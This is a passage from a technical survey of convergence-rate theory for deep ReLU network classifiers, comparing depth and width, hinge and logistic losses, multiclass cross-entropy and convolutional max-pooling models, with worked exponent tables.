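Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function on the cube can be built from sums and continuous functions of one variable, so some composition always exists. This does not remove the curse of dimensionality, because the functions in the construction can be extremely rough. If a composition with d* = 2 represents one of the hardest functions of 784 variables with β = 2, its effective smoothness can be at most about 0.005. Otherwise the network would converge faster than the lower bound allows. The assumption that matters is therefore that the stages are smooth, and nobody has verified that for image data.

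As with smoothness, no finite sample can directly show whether the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, because a smooth curve, which is a one-dimensional surface, can pass through any finite set of images. Estimates of the dimension of image datasets give some indirect evidence about the inputs, but not about whether η varies smoothly along the surface.

Comparing networks with simpler methods would be more informative. If the inputs lie on a four-dimensional surface, a small cube of side h around an input contains about n·h^4 training examples instead of n·h^784, so methods that average nearby labels also avoid the curse of dimensionality. They get no comparable benefit when η is a composition that uses every pixel. For regression, Schmidt-Hieber proved that wavelet methods, another classical alternative, can converge more slowly than networks when the target is a composition. If the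 low-dimensional surface fully explained the network's rate, a good local method should learn digits at about the same rate. A consistently steeper learning curve for the network would be evidence of structure in η itself.

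## Should the extra size go into depth or width?

Most of the theorems so far use a network with depth of order log n, width that grows like a power of n, and few nonzero weights. The limit on nonzero weights is awkward in practice because Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem fixes how many weights are nonzero but not which ones. Finding the best network in the class therefore also means searching over patterns of connections.

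Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, show that regression does not need this limit. Fully connected networks, in which each unit feeds every unit of the next layer, reach the same exponent, and the growth can go into either width or depth. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, let both vary at once. A network with width of order N log N and depth of order L log L can approximate any function of d variables with smoothness β to within order

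(NL)^(-2β/d).

Apart from logarithmic factors, only the product NL matters. This theorem covers only approximation, but Hu and colleagues use it to prove a convergence rate for classifiers.

The table compares the families, ignoring logarithmic factors. The numbers are for d = d* = 5, β = 2 and q = 1, where d* is the number of variables in each function of a composition. The exponents in the regression rows are for mean squared error, so they are not comparable with the others.

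| Network | Size | Exponent of the rate | Proved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, depth log n (Kim and colleagues) | width n^(d/(β(q+2)+d)) = n^0.45 | β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d) = 0.36 | classification, smooth η |
| Sparse, depth log n (Meyer; Hu and colleagues) | n^((d-1)q/(β(q+2)+(d-1)q)) = n^0.40 nonzero weights | β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+(d-1)q) = 0.40 | classification, smooth boundary, constant separation |
| Sparse, fixed depth, growing width | n^(d*/(2β+d*)) = n^0.56 nonzero weights | 2β/(2β+d*) = 0.44 | regression |
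| Fully connected, depth log n (Kohler and Langer) | width n^(d*/(2(2β+d*))) = n^0.28 | 2β/(2β+d*) = 0.44 | regression |
| Fully connected, fixed width (Kohler and Langer) | depth n^0.28, same formula | 2β/(2β+d*) = 0.44 | regression |
| Fully connected, depth and width trade off (Hu and colleagues) | NL of order n^0.20, half the exponent in the second row | β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+(d-1)q) = 0.40 | classification, smooth boundary, constant separation |

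The last row includes classifiers of fixed depth, because the product can grow through width alone. The fixed depth can still be large. For a boundary whose height is a function of four variables with β = 2, the smallest depth in the theorem of Lu and colleagues is 440 layers.

The regression results partly carry over to classification. If the labels are 0 and 1, the regression function is η, and predicting the more probable label gives an excess risk of at most twice the root-mean-square error. The theorem of Kohler and Langer therefore gives an excess-risk rate of log³n · n^(-β/(2β+d*)), which has the best possible exponent when nothing is known about the noise. For q = 1, the usual conversion from squared error gives an exponent of 0.30, compared with 0.36 for the sparse network in the first row. The log⁶n factor in Kohler and Langer's regression bound also keeps that bound above 1 until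 n is about 2·10^23, even with every constant set to 1.

### Why the product needs only half the exponent

Part of the explanation is that a dense layer of width N has about N² weights. A whole dense network has at most 2N²L, as *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* notes, whereas the sparse networks have about N log n nonzero weights. In the earlier example with d = 10, β = 2, q = 1 and a million examples, the sparse network was 5,600 units wide and 14 layers deep, with 78,000 nonzero weights. A dense network of the same depth has about as many weights when it is 75 units wide. This is about the square root of 5,600, so the exponent of the width halves.

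This does not explain the role of depth, because doubling the number of layers only doubles the number of weights. The missing factor comes from the VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC-dimension of a ReLU network with S weights and L layers lies between

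c·S·L·log(S/L) and C·S·L·log S,

where c and C are constants. Putting S = N²L into the upper bound gives N²L², up to a logarithm, so depth and width count equally. In the last row of the table, the network has to place about n^0.40 separate bumps of the boundary correctly. N²L² must therefore be at least about n^0.40, and NL at least about n^0.20.

The lower bound uses a technique called bit extraction, which shows how depth adds capacity without adding many weights. Each of k weights stores m binary digits, such as 0.0110…, and each digit is the label of one point. The input specifies a weight and a position. The first layer selects the weight, and the later layers strip off its digits one at a time until they reach the right position.

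In the simplest version, the network has 3 + 5m layers and 2 + k + 32m weights and biases, and can label mk points in every possible way. With m = 100 and k = 3,200, it has 503 layers and 6,402 weights and biases, and can label 320,000 points. Bartlett and colleagues obtain the extra logarithm by extracting several digits at once. If each unit's output were piecewise constant, such as 0 or 1, the VC-dimension would grow only like S log S, regardless of depth.

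### What depth buys

Depth lets a network approximate multiplication accurately without being very wide. Lu and colleagues show that a network with width of order N and depth of order L can approximate a polynomial with an error of at most order N^(-L). Ignoring constants, a network can reach an error of one millionth with N = 1,000 and L = 2, with N = 100 and L = 3, or with N = 10 and L = 6. Because the error shrinks exponentially with depth, the sparse networks need a depth of only order log n.

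Some depth is essential. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, note that ReLU networks need more than one hidden layer to reach an error of S^(-β/d) for smooth functions, and that order log S layers are enough. For some special functions the gap is much wider. Bartlett and colleagues cite Telgarsky's example of a network with L layers and about L units. A network with only about L^(1/3) layers needs at least about 2^(L^(1/3)) units to match it. If the constants are 1, a 20-layer network needs at least about a million units to match one with 8,000 layers. These functions oscillate extremely fast, though, and nothing suggests that a typical η does.

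Depth also lets the network compose functions by computing one stage after another. The earlier example combined 784 pixels in five stages, using 263 functions of at most four variables each. In the wide construction of Kohler and Langer, the network computes the functions within each stage in parallel, so its depth is five times that of a network for one function, which is still of order log n.

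The deep construction computes all 263 functions in sequence, so it must also carry the pixels and earlier results forward. Two units can copy a number z through a layer, because z = max(0, z) - max(0, -z). The construction reserves 2,092 units per layer for this copying.

### What very deep, narrow networks cost

A narrow network can have few weights only if each weight stores a lot of information. Describing a function of d variables with smoothness β to within ε takes about ε^(-d/β) bits. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk show that networks with ordinary depth use about ε^(-d/β) weights, each with a precision of order log(1/ε) bits. The deepest networks use about ε^(-d/(2β)) weights to encode the function, each holding about ε^(-d/(2β)) bits.

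For d = 10, β = 2, q = 1 and a million examples, the network must approximate η to within 0.18, which takes about 5,600 bits. A very deep network would divide these among 75 weights of 75 bits each, more than the 53 significant bits of a standard double-precision number. With ten million examples, each weight would need about 154 bits.

At ordinary precision, therefore, a narrow network loses its advantage. If each weight holds only order log(1/ε) bits, the error cannot fall faster than about S^(-β/d), where S is the number of weights, so S must grow with the full exponent. A dense network of depth log n reaches that many weights when its width grows with half the exponent. A network of fixed width must grow in depth with the full exponent, which in this example means n^0.63 layers instead of n^0.31.

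*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) studies this exchange for functions of one variable with smoothness 1. As the number of bits per weight increases, the best achievable error falls exponentially, then like a power of the number of bits, and then stops falling. Based on a count of bits, it stops at roughly L·log₂N bits per weight, or about 330 bits for a network with N = 10 units per layer and L = 100 layers. The paper also shows how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one with low-precision weights that computes the same function. Each weight is then easier to store, but the total number of bits does not shrink.

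The weights can also become very large. Ou and colleagues report that in earlier constructions whose depth could grow faster than their width, the largest weight grew at least exponentially with depth. Their own construction keeps every weight between -1 and 1.

Large weights matter for the last row of the table because Hu and colleagues don't limit the weights, but their covering bound contains the logarithm of the largest one. If that weight grows exponentially with L, the bound becomes N²L³ instead of N²L². The proof then no longer supports the stated rate for very deep networks, although it still works at depths of order log n, where the extra factor is only logarithmic. The VC-dimension does not depend on the size of the weights, so a proof based on it should avoid the problem.

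*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) proves that the fastest approximation rate requires depth to grow almost linearly with the number of weights. It also requires a discontinuous choice of weights, so an arbitrarily small change in the target can force a jump in the weights. This follows from storing information in digits, since 0.0111… and 0.1000… are almost equal but encode completely different labels. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so it seems unlikely to find such an encoding. Lu and colleagues note that the result covers the worst case, and that many functions of practical interest may still allow a continuous choice.

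The constants also vary widely between proofs. For a function of four variables with β = 2, the "fixed width" in Kohler and Langer's theorem is about 9.3 million units, though they did not try to reduce it. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk use a width of only 2d + 10, or 18 units. A network of fixed width needs at least d + 1 units per layer to approximate every continuous function, which is 785 for an image with 784 pixels.

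These results favour a depth of order log n, with any further size added as width. That depth is enough for multiplication and composition, and the wider network reaches the same guaranteed rate with weights of ordinary precision. The comparison is for the worst-case smooth function, so extra depth may still help with the particular functions found in image or text data.

### What a wrong size costs

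Hu and colleagues also work out what happens when the network grows at the wrong speed. Suppose that NL grows like n^(r/2), and that the separation exponent equals q along the whole boundary. Up to logarithms, the guaranteed excess risk is of order

n^(-rβ(q+1)/((d-1)q)) if the network is too small, and

n^(-(1-r)(q+1)/(q+2)) if it is too large.

The first expression is the approximation error. A network of this size can approximate the boundary to within about n^(-rβ/(d-1)), and raising that to the power 1 + 1/q gives the excess risk. The second is the estimation error, (V/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)), for a class whose size V is about n^r. For d = 5, β = 2 and q = 1, the two errors are equal at r = 0.4.

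| r | NL at n = 10^6 | Guaranteed rate | Value at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | n^(-0.2) | 0.063 |
| 0.4 | 16 | n^(-0.4) | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 126 | n^(-0.2) | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 501 | n^(-0.07) | 0.40 |

The values of NL leave out constants and logarithms, so only their growth is meaningful.

The rates at r = 0.2 and r = 0.7 are the same, but only the rate at r = 0.2 reflects a proven limitation. The VC-dimension there is only about n^0.2, and a class that small cannot approximate every smooth boundary closely enough, so convergence is slower for some boundaries whatever the training method. At r = 0.7 the upper bound is weaker, but this does not prove that the larger network does worse.

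For example, suppose a large network fits every training label, including the noisy ones. It could follow the Bayes classifier almost everywhere, with a very thin spike around each noisy example, and have excess risk close to zero. Another network in the same class could fit the same labels and be wrong almost everywhere else. The bound has to cover both because it assumes only that training finds a network with the fewest training errors. It doesn't address which of them gradient descent tends to find, which matters most for over-parametrised networks.

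The guarantee also weakens by different amounts depending on whether r is too low or too high. In the example, lowering r by 0.1 reduces the exponent by 0.10, and raising r by 0.1 reduces it by 0.07. With 20 inputs, the order reverses. The best r is then 0.76, which gives an exponent of 0.16. The exponent falls to 0.14 if r is 0.1 too low and to 0.09 if r is 0.1 too high. In high dimension, the bound therefore gives more reason to avoid a network that is too large than one that is too small, although the loss from a network that is too large may not occur in practice.

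### Choosing the size from the data

The right size depends on β and q, which are unknown, and the simplest way to choose it is the data splitting described earlier. Kim and colleagues let the training part approach the whole sample as n grows, whereas Kohler and Langer suggest training on about half. Training on half doesn't change the exponent, but at a rate of n^(-0.25) it multiplies the error bound by 2^0.25, an increase of about 19%.

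The held-out part must be large enough to choose reliably. Kim and colleagues require that the best rate divided by the number of held-out examples tend to zero, but this always holds, because the rate itself tends to zero. What the argument needs is that the error from choosing be small compared with the rate. With M candidates and n₂ held-out examples, the earlier formula for the estimation error gives roughly

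(log M / n₂)^((q+1)/(q+2)).

This exponent is always larger than the one in the network's own rate, so holding out a fixed share of the data is enough.

If the depth is fixed at order log n, 20 candidate widths are enough to go from two units to about a million, doubling each time. One of them is within a factor of two of the ideal width, and an error of that size changes only the constant in the convergence rate. With 500,000 held-out examples and q = 1, choosing among 20 networks adds about 0.0003 to the excess risk, compared with 0.03 from the network's own rate in the example with d = 10 and β = 2.

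A sparsity penalty avoids holding data back. Training minimises the average loss plus a charge that grows with the number of nonzero weights, so an extra weight is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than its charge. The charge should be about as large as the random error that it guards against. For the squared loss, this error is of order V/n regardless of q. For the hinge loss, it is of order (V/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)), which depends on the unknown q. Setting the charge as if q were 0 is safe, but the resulting guarantee is only

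n^(-β(q+1)/(2β(q+1)+d)), up to logarithms.

A Bayesian prior can work in much the same way. If the prior gives networks with S nonzero weights a total probability of about exp(-c·S·log n), for a constant c, then the negative log posterior adds a penalty of about c·S·log n to the total training loss. The method can therefore consider every size without knowing β. If the prior also puts enough probability near good approximations, and η stays away from 0 and 1, balancing the two errors gives a squared error in η of order n^(-2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms. A squared loss with a suitable penalty gives the same rate. As with the regression results, the resulting bound on excess risk is not tight when q is above 0.

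For d = 10, β = 2 and q = 1, these arguments guarantee the following exponents.

| How the size is chosen | Exponent |
|---|---|
| β and q known, hinge loss | 0.25 |
| Splitting the data, hinge loss | 0.25 |
| Sparsity penalty set for q = 0, hinge loss | 0.22 |
| Sparsity penalty with squared loss, or Bayesian prior | 0.19 |

If q = 0, all four exponents are the same. Splitting the data keeps the full rate for larger q because it compares the classifiers by their errors on new examples, so it needs no penalty that depends on q. It also works with ordinary fully connected networks, whereas a penalty on the number of nonzero weights changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly.

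## Does the training loss affect the rate?

The best exponents proved so far are for networks that minimise either the hinge loss or the number of errors on the sample. Most practitioners use the logistic loss, partly because it is smooth and so easier to minimise by gradient descent. The known guarantees for the logistic loss are weaker, but it is less clear that classifiers trained with it converge more slowly as the sample grows.

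### What each loss estimates

With unlimited data, as noted earlier, minimising the hinge loss gives the Bayes classifier and minimising the logistic loss gives the log odds. The hinge result follows from the expected loss at a single input, which for an output f between -1 and 1 is

η(1 - f) + (1 - η)(1 + f) = 1 - (2η - 1)f.

This is linear in f, so the minimum lies at an endpoint. The minimisers of the square and logistic losses vary with η.

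| Loss | Best output | η = 0.6 | η = 0.99 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Bayes classifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square | 2η - 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Logistic | log(η/(1 - η)) | 0.41 | 4.6 | infinite |

The infinite entry causes trouble because no network can come uniformly close to an infinite target. Earlier analyses often assumed that the log odds were bounded, which excludes every problem in which the input determines the label. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2023), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, removed that assumption. They measure the error in the probability that the network predicts, p = 1/(1 + exp(-f)), instead of the error in f. The excess logistic risk is the average over inputs of

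KL(η, p) = η·log(η/p) + (1 - η)·log((1 - η)/(1 - p)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. It can be small even when the log odds are infinite. With η = 1 and p = 0.99, for example, it is about 0.01.

If η has smoothness β, a suitably sized ReLU network with the lowest logistic loss on the sample has expected excess logistic risk of at most a constant times (log⁵n / n)^(β/(β+d)). The proof controls the variance by replacing the loss of the ideal output with a truncated version wherever η is very close to 0 or 1. The constants are large. For d = 4, β = 2 and a million examples, the estimation term is more than 85 times V, the logarithm of the covering number, even with the tightest limit the theorem permits on the network's outputs.

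### The cost of the square root

A bound on surrogate risk becomes a bound on misclassification through one of these inequalities:

- excess risk ≤ excess hinge risk
- excess risk ≤ (excess square risk)^(1/2)
- excess risk ≤ (2 · excess logistic risk)^(1/2)

The square root arises because a wrong label adds |2η - 1| to the excess risk but may add as little as (2η - 1)²/2 to the excess logistic risk. For example, if an input has η = 0.51 and the network's output is just below zero, the network predicts the wrong label, which adds 0.02 to the excess risk. It also adds about 0.02 to the excess hinge risk, but only 0.0002 to the excess logistic risk, because the predicted probability is almost 0.5, which is close to η.

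No power above 1/2 can hold for every distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove this by contradiction, since a larger power would turn their logistic rate into a misclassification rate faster than the minimax rate when η is very smooth. The example gives a more direct proof. If η is the same at every input and moves halfway toward 1/2, the excess risk halves while the excess logistic risk falls to a quarter.

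Under the noise condition, fewer inputs have |2η - 1| near zero, so the power rises to (q+1)/(q+2). This is the conversion factor in the earlier rate for Barron functions.

### Is logistic training really slower?

If η has the compositional structure described earlier, then without a noise condition the exponent is β_eff/(2β_eff + d*) for hinge training and β_eff/(2β_eff + 2d*) for logistic training. The latter is half the exponent of the excess logistic risk. With d* = 4 and β = 2, the guarantees compare as follows.

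| | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Data needed to halve the bound | 16 times as much | 64 times as much |
| Rate at n = 10^6, without logarithms | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rate at n = 10^6, with logarithms | 0.23 | 0.89 |

With constants set to 1, the logistic bound does not fall below the coin-flip limit of 1/2 until n is about 150 million.

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues infer from this comparison that logistic training is suboptimal for classification, because it estimates the exact value of η when only the sign of 2η - 1 matters. This could plausibly cause some inefficiency, but the comparison does not prove that it does. The exponent 0.17 comes from an upper bound obtained by conversion, so the true error may fall faster. A proof would need distributions on which logistic-trained networks misclassify inputs at the slower rate, and neither paper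 provides any. The evidence supports only the weaker claim in the 2025 paper's introduction, that such networks "may be suboptimal".

A matching lower bound exists, but it is for the excess logistic risk. The distributions used to prove it have evenly spread inputs and a continuous η that stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 almost everywhere. A continuous function on the cube cannot cross 1/2 without taking values near it, so under each of these distributions the same label is more probable at every input. The Bayes classifier is therefore constant, which makes classification trivial.

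Under the logistic loss, the difficulty comes from estimating small probabilities. Suppose that in each small cube of side h, the probability η of the rare label is either zero or a bump of height h^β. About n·h^d training examples fall in the cube, and it takes about h^(-β) labels to see one rare label and tell the two cases apart. These two numbers are equal when h = n^(-1/(β+d)), so the excess logistic risk is of order h^β = n^(-β/(β+d)).

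The two steps of the argument for 0.17 therefore have their worst cases at different inputs. The logistic rate is slow because of inputs with η near 0 or 1, while the square root is needed because of inputs with η near 1/2. For example, an error of 0.01 in the predicted probability adds 0.01 to the divergence when η = 0, but only 0.0002 when η = 1/2.

If few inputs have η near 0 or 1, an error of ξ in the estimated probability typically adds only order ξ² to the excess logistic risk. Setting ξ² equal to the estimation error, ξ^(-d/β)/n, gives an excess logistic risk of n^(-2β/(2β+d)). Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, prove this rate up to logarithms, using a truncated divergence. The square root of this rate is n^(-β/(2β+d)), which has the same exponent as the hinge loss rate without a noise condition.

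Combining these rates with the improved conversion for larger q gives the following exponents for a smooth η with d = 4 and β = 2.

| Training loss | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Logistic, few inputs with η near 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Logistic, no restriction near 0 or 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The hinge loss still has better rates at larger q, but here too the logistic exponents may be due more to the conversion than to the training. The proofs of super-fast rates for the square loss under a hard margin directly bound how often the output has the wrong sign, and a similar argument might improve the logistic rates.

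A distribution that mixes the two kinds of input could still slow logistic training. In this example, the recommended logistic network is about n^0.67 wide, compared with n^0.50 for the hinge loss at q = 0, because it must approximate very small probabilities. The extra width makes it easier for the network to fit noise where η is near 1/2. It is an open question whether this harms classification.

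### Why the noise condition does not speed up the logistic risk

Having few inputs with η near 1/2 helps classification because the best label changes abruptly at 1/2. The log odds, however, pass smoothly through zero at that point and become infinite only at η = 0 and η = 1, where the noise condition usually imposes no limit. With suitable constants, the distributions with a constant Bayes classifier satisfy the noise condition for every q, yet reducing their logistic risk is as hard as it is without the condition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the condition can generally improve the logistic rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

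The noise-free case, in which η is 0 or 1 at almost every input, is an exception. Zhang and colleagues announce a rate of 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, for both the excess risk and the excess logistic risk when η also has the compositional structure. They leave open the best logistic rate in one borderline case, where the noise condition holds with a constant of exactly 1 for every t up to 1, which forces some inputs to have nearly certain labels.

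### Nearly certain labels

When labels are noise-free, the bound on excess risk also needs no square root. A misclassified point counts as 1 in the excess risk and at least log 2, or about 0.69, in the logistic loss, so the excess risk is at most about 1.44 times the excess logistic risk.

Kim and colleagues use nearly certain labels to justify logistic training when the boundary between the classes is smooth. With boundary smoothness β and margin exponent γ, their rate for the excess risk is

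n^(-κ)·(log n)^(3κ+1), with κ = β/(β + (d-1)/γ).

Up to logarithmic factors, this rate is the same as the hinge-loss rate for the same boundary with q = ∞. When γ = 1, κ equals β/(β+d-1), the exponent in Petersen and Voigtlaender's lower bound for noise-free labels, so no other loss can give a better exponent in that case.

The network in the proof approximates the Bayes classifier multiplied by a number F that grows with n. Large outputs give a small logistic loss when their sign matches the label but a large loss when it doesn't, so the labels must become more certain as F grows. The theorem requires |log(η/(1 - η))| to exceed F = κ(log n - 3·log log n), except on a fraction of inputs of order exp(-F).

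For d = 10, β = 2 and γ = 9, κ is 0.67. If the unspecified constant is 1, then with a million examples η must be within 0.019 of 0 or 1 for about 98% of inputs. With a billion examples, it must be within about 0.0004 of 0 or 1 for all but 0.04% of inputs. This condition is stronger than Kim and colleagues suggest when they describe it as applying to "most" data. As n increases, F grows without limit and the permitted fraction of exceptions shrinks to zero, so even a small fixed fraction of ambiguous inputs would eventually violate the condition. A fixed distribution can therefore satisfy it at every n only if its labels are noise-free.

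### Hinge and logistic loss on pairs of image classes

Kim and colleagues also compared the two losses on images. They chose two hard-to-distinguish classes from each of three datasets: the digits 5 and 7 from MNIST, the digits 4 and 9 from SVHN (street photographs of house numbers), and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The MNIST network had five hidden layers with between 150 and 1,200 units each, and the other two networks were convolutional. The table gives the average test accuracy over 100 random training sets, hinge loss first, logistic loss second. The paper labels these numbers as test errors, but they are clearly accuracies, since they rise with the sample size.

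| Dataset | 50 images per class | 500 per class | 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.932 / 0.936 | 0.981 / 0.980 | 0.9929 / 0.9925 |
| SVHN | 0.788 / 0.785 | 0.950 / 0.955 | 0.980 / 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.663 / 0.670 | 0.776 / 0.780 | 0.876 / 0.879 |

The differences are small, and the logistic loss is slightly ahead in all three CIFAR-10 comparisons. Judging whether they are real requires correcting the paper's other incorrect label, "standard error". Under that label, the paper reports 0.07 for the hinge loss on SVHN with 50 images per class. Over 100 runs, this would imply a standard deviation of 0.7, but values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5. The column must therefore contain standard deviations, and the true standard errors are about a tenth as large. On that reading, the logistic loss's lead of 0.003 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images per class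 is about 3.5 standard errors. However, the standard training set contains only 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, so the 100 "random" training sets at that size were probably identical, and the spread would then reflect only the randomness of training.

How the errors change with sample size is more relevant to a convergence rate. On CIFAR-10, the logistic error is 98% of the hinge error at all three sample sizes. If the logistic error fell with exponent 0.17 and the hinge error with exponent 0.25, this ratio would grow by a factor of about 1.5 between 50 and 5,000 images per class. On MNIST, the ratio rose by a factor of only about 1.1.

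This does not contradict the theory, because image labels are mostly close to certain, and logistic training also has a good guarantee in that case. The comparison also uses networks of fixed size and measures total error, which includes the error of the Bayes classifier. A better test would use simulated data with η near 1/2 for some inputs and near 0 for others, where logistic training might do worse.

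### More than two classes

With K classes, a network usually has K outputs f_1, …, f_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_k) by the sum exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K). The logistic loss becomes the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed class. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber study how fast the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

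The average Kullback-Leibler divergence can be infinite even for a very simple class of functions. Suppose there are two classes, every label is a coin toss, and the input is a single number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Let the class of functions contain one that gives label +1 probability 0 below 1/3 and probability 1 above 2/3. In a sample of 10, the chance that every input falls in one of these two regions with the matching label is about 1 in 59,000. The function then has zero training loss, so training can select it. Its divergence is infinite because it gives probability 0 to labels that occur half the time. Since such samples have positive probability, the average is infinite too. The function's excess risk is still zero, because every classifier errs half the time on coin tosses.

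Bos and Schmidt-Hieber therefore cap the logarithm of the ratio of each true probability to its predicted probability at some B of at least 2. With B = 2, the cap takes effect when the true probability is more than about 7.4 times the predicted one. The capped divergence still controls the error in the probabilities.

The rate depends on how often the true probabilities are small. The small value bound with index α requires, for every class k,

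P(p_k(X) ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α,

where p_k(x) is the probability of class k at input x. It resembles the noise condition, but it favours different distributions. A large q means that few inputs have η near 1/2, whereas a large α means that few inputs have any class with a probability near zero. If η(x) = x and inputs are evenly spread, both q and α are 1. If some class is impossible on a positive share of the inputs, only α = 0 is allowed. Many image problems are probably like this, since a clear photograph of a truck has essentially no chance of being labelled a frog.

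For α between 0 and 1 and class probabilities of smoothness β, the capped risk of a suitable sparse network is, up to logarithms, at most of order

K^(((1+α)β+(3+α)d)/((1+α)β+d)) · n^(-(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)).

The network need not minimise the training loss exactly, as long as it comes within about this distance of the minimum. When α = 1, the power of n is the best possible, and a larger α cannot improve it. When α = 0 and K = 2, the power matches the one in Zhang and colleagues' rate, which has a smaller logarithmic factor. For d = 4 and β = 2, their factor is about 80 at a million examples, compared with about 36,000 in Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's bound on the uncapped divergence.

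The theorem is about estimating probabilities, but it also bounds misclassification. If the classifier picks the class with the highest predicted probability, its excess risk is at most the sum of the errors in the K probabilities. That sum is at most a constant times the square root of the capped divergence, so the exponent in the convergence rate halves, as it does with two classes.

The bound grows steeply with the number of classes K. For d = 4, β = 2 and α = 0, it scales like K^2.33 n^(-0.33), so keeping it constant requires n to grow like K^7. Going from 2 classes to 10 would then take about 78,000 times as much data, or about 3,100 times as much with α = 1. Most of the dependence on K comes from the approximation error, which the proof bounds by order K^(3+α)/M^(1+α), up to a logarithm, where larger M means a finer approximation. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber prove no lower bound that grows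 with K, so the actual effect of extra classes may be much smaller.

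## Do the results extend to convolutional networks and transformers?

Nearly all the rates so far are for networks in which any unit may feed any unit of the next layer. Many image classifiers use convolutional layers instead, and modern language models are transformers.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. With a filter of M by M weights, the output at pixel (i, j) is

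max(0, b + sum of w_st · x_(i+s-1, j+t-1) over s and t from 1 to M),

where pixels beyond the edge count as zero. Each unit depends only on nearby pixels, and all positions share the same weights and bias. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a 3 by 3 filter has 10 numbers to learn, whereas a dense layer of the same size has 615,440. A layer usually applies several filters in parallel, and the output of each one forms a channel. Distant pixels can interact only through several layers. With 3 by 3 filters, it takes 14 layers before one unit can depend on the full width of the image.

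### Finding an object anywhere in the image

Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of image classifiers*, proposed an assumption on η that suits such layers, the hierarchical max-pooling model. Someone looking for a traffic sign might check each part of an image, estimate the probability that it contains the sign, and take the largest of these as the probability for the whole image:

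η(x) = maximum over positions of f(patch at that position).

The function f has several levels. For a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, 16 functions each turn a block of 2 by 2 pixels into one number, four functions each combine four neighbouring results, and a last function combines those four outputs. Each of the 21 functions has four inputs and smoothness β, which must be at least 1. A 28 by 28 image contains 441 such patches, including overlapping ones, and the same 21 functions apply to each.

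The maximum over patches approximates the probability that the image contains the object. If two patches each have an independent 50% chance of containing the sign, the image has a 75% chance, but the model gives 50%. The model also requires the parts of the object to keep fixed distances from one another. *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a hierarchical max-pooling model* (Walter, 2021) relaxes this requirement with additional local pooling. For decisions about several objects, such as whether an image contains exactly three of five given signs, Kohler and colleagues apply another smooth function to several maxima.

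For a single object, they prove that a convolutional network with the lowest squared loss on the sample has expected excess risk of at most a constant times

√(log d) · log²n · n^(-β/(2β+4)),

where d is the number of pixels. The number of channels stays fixed, and the depth grows like n^(1/(β+2)). For β = 2, a million examples and a constant of 1, each of the 21 functions needs about 32 layers, which gives 675 layers in total. The theorem needs no limit on the number of nonzero weights.

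The compositional theorem gives the same exponent for fully connected networks with d* = 4 and q = 0. Convolution therefore does not improve the exponent here, but it can improve the constant. A fully connected network has to learn the 21 functions separately at each of the 441 positions, or 9,261 functions in all. Its estimation error is roughly what the convolutional network would have with 1/441 of the data. With an exponent of 0.25, this makes the bound about 4.6 times as large. This compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that fully connected networks must do worse.

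In a simulation they did much worse. Kohler and colleagues generated 32-by-32-pixel images, each containing three shapes, and trained classifiers to detect whether at least one shape was a circle, which was true half the time. The table gives the median test error over 25 datasets.

| Classifier | 1,000 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 5% | 2% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial kernel | 42% | 39% |
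| Fully connected network | 46% | 45% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48% | 46% |

The gap was far smaller on real photographs. With 2,000 greyscale images of cars and ships from CIFAR-10, the convolutional network misclassified 16% of test images and the fully connected one 22%. The gap may have been smaller because objects in CIFAR-10 images usually fill most of the frame, so there are fewer positions to search.

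### Why one published rate is so slow

Kohler and Langer (2020), in *Statistical theory for image classification using deep convolutional neural networks*, analysed the same model with the logistic loss. Up to a factor of log n, their bound on the excess risk is

n^(-min(β/(4β+8), 1/8)).

For β = 2 the exponent is 1/8, so halving the bound takes 256 times as much data, compared with 16 times for the squared loss. A smoother η does not help, because the exponent never exceeds 1/8.

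Zhang and colleagues point out that the best possible exponent for this model is β/(2β+4) without a noise condition. The max-pooling model is a special case of their compositions with d* = 4, so their upper bound applies. Their lower bound is for the wider class, but it also holds for the max-pooling model. A 2 by 2 pixel image has only one position for a 2 by 2 patch, so η can be any smooth function of four variables, and Audibert and Tsybakov's lower bound gives the same exponent.

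The slow rate comes from the proof. Ignoring logarithms, Kohler and Langer bound the excess logistic risk by a multiple of

max(L₁, L₂)/√n + 1/L₁^(β/2) + 1/L₂,

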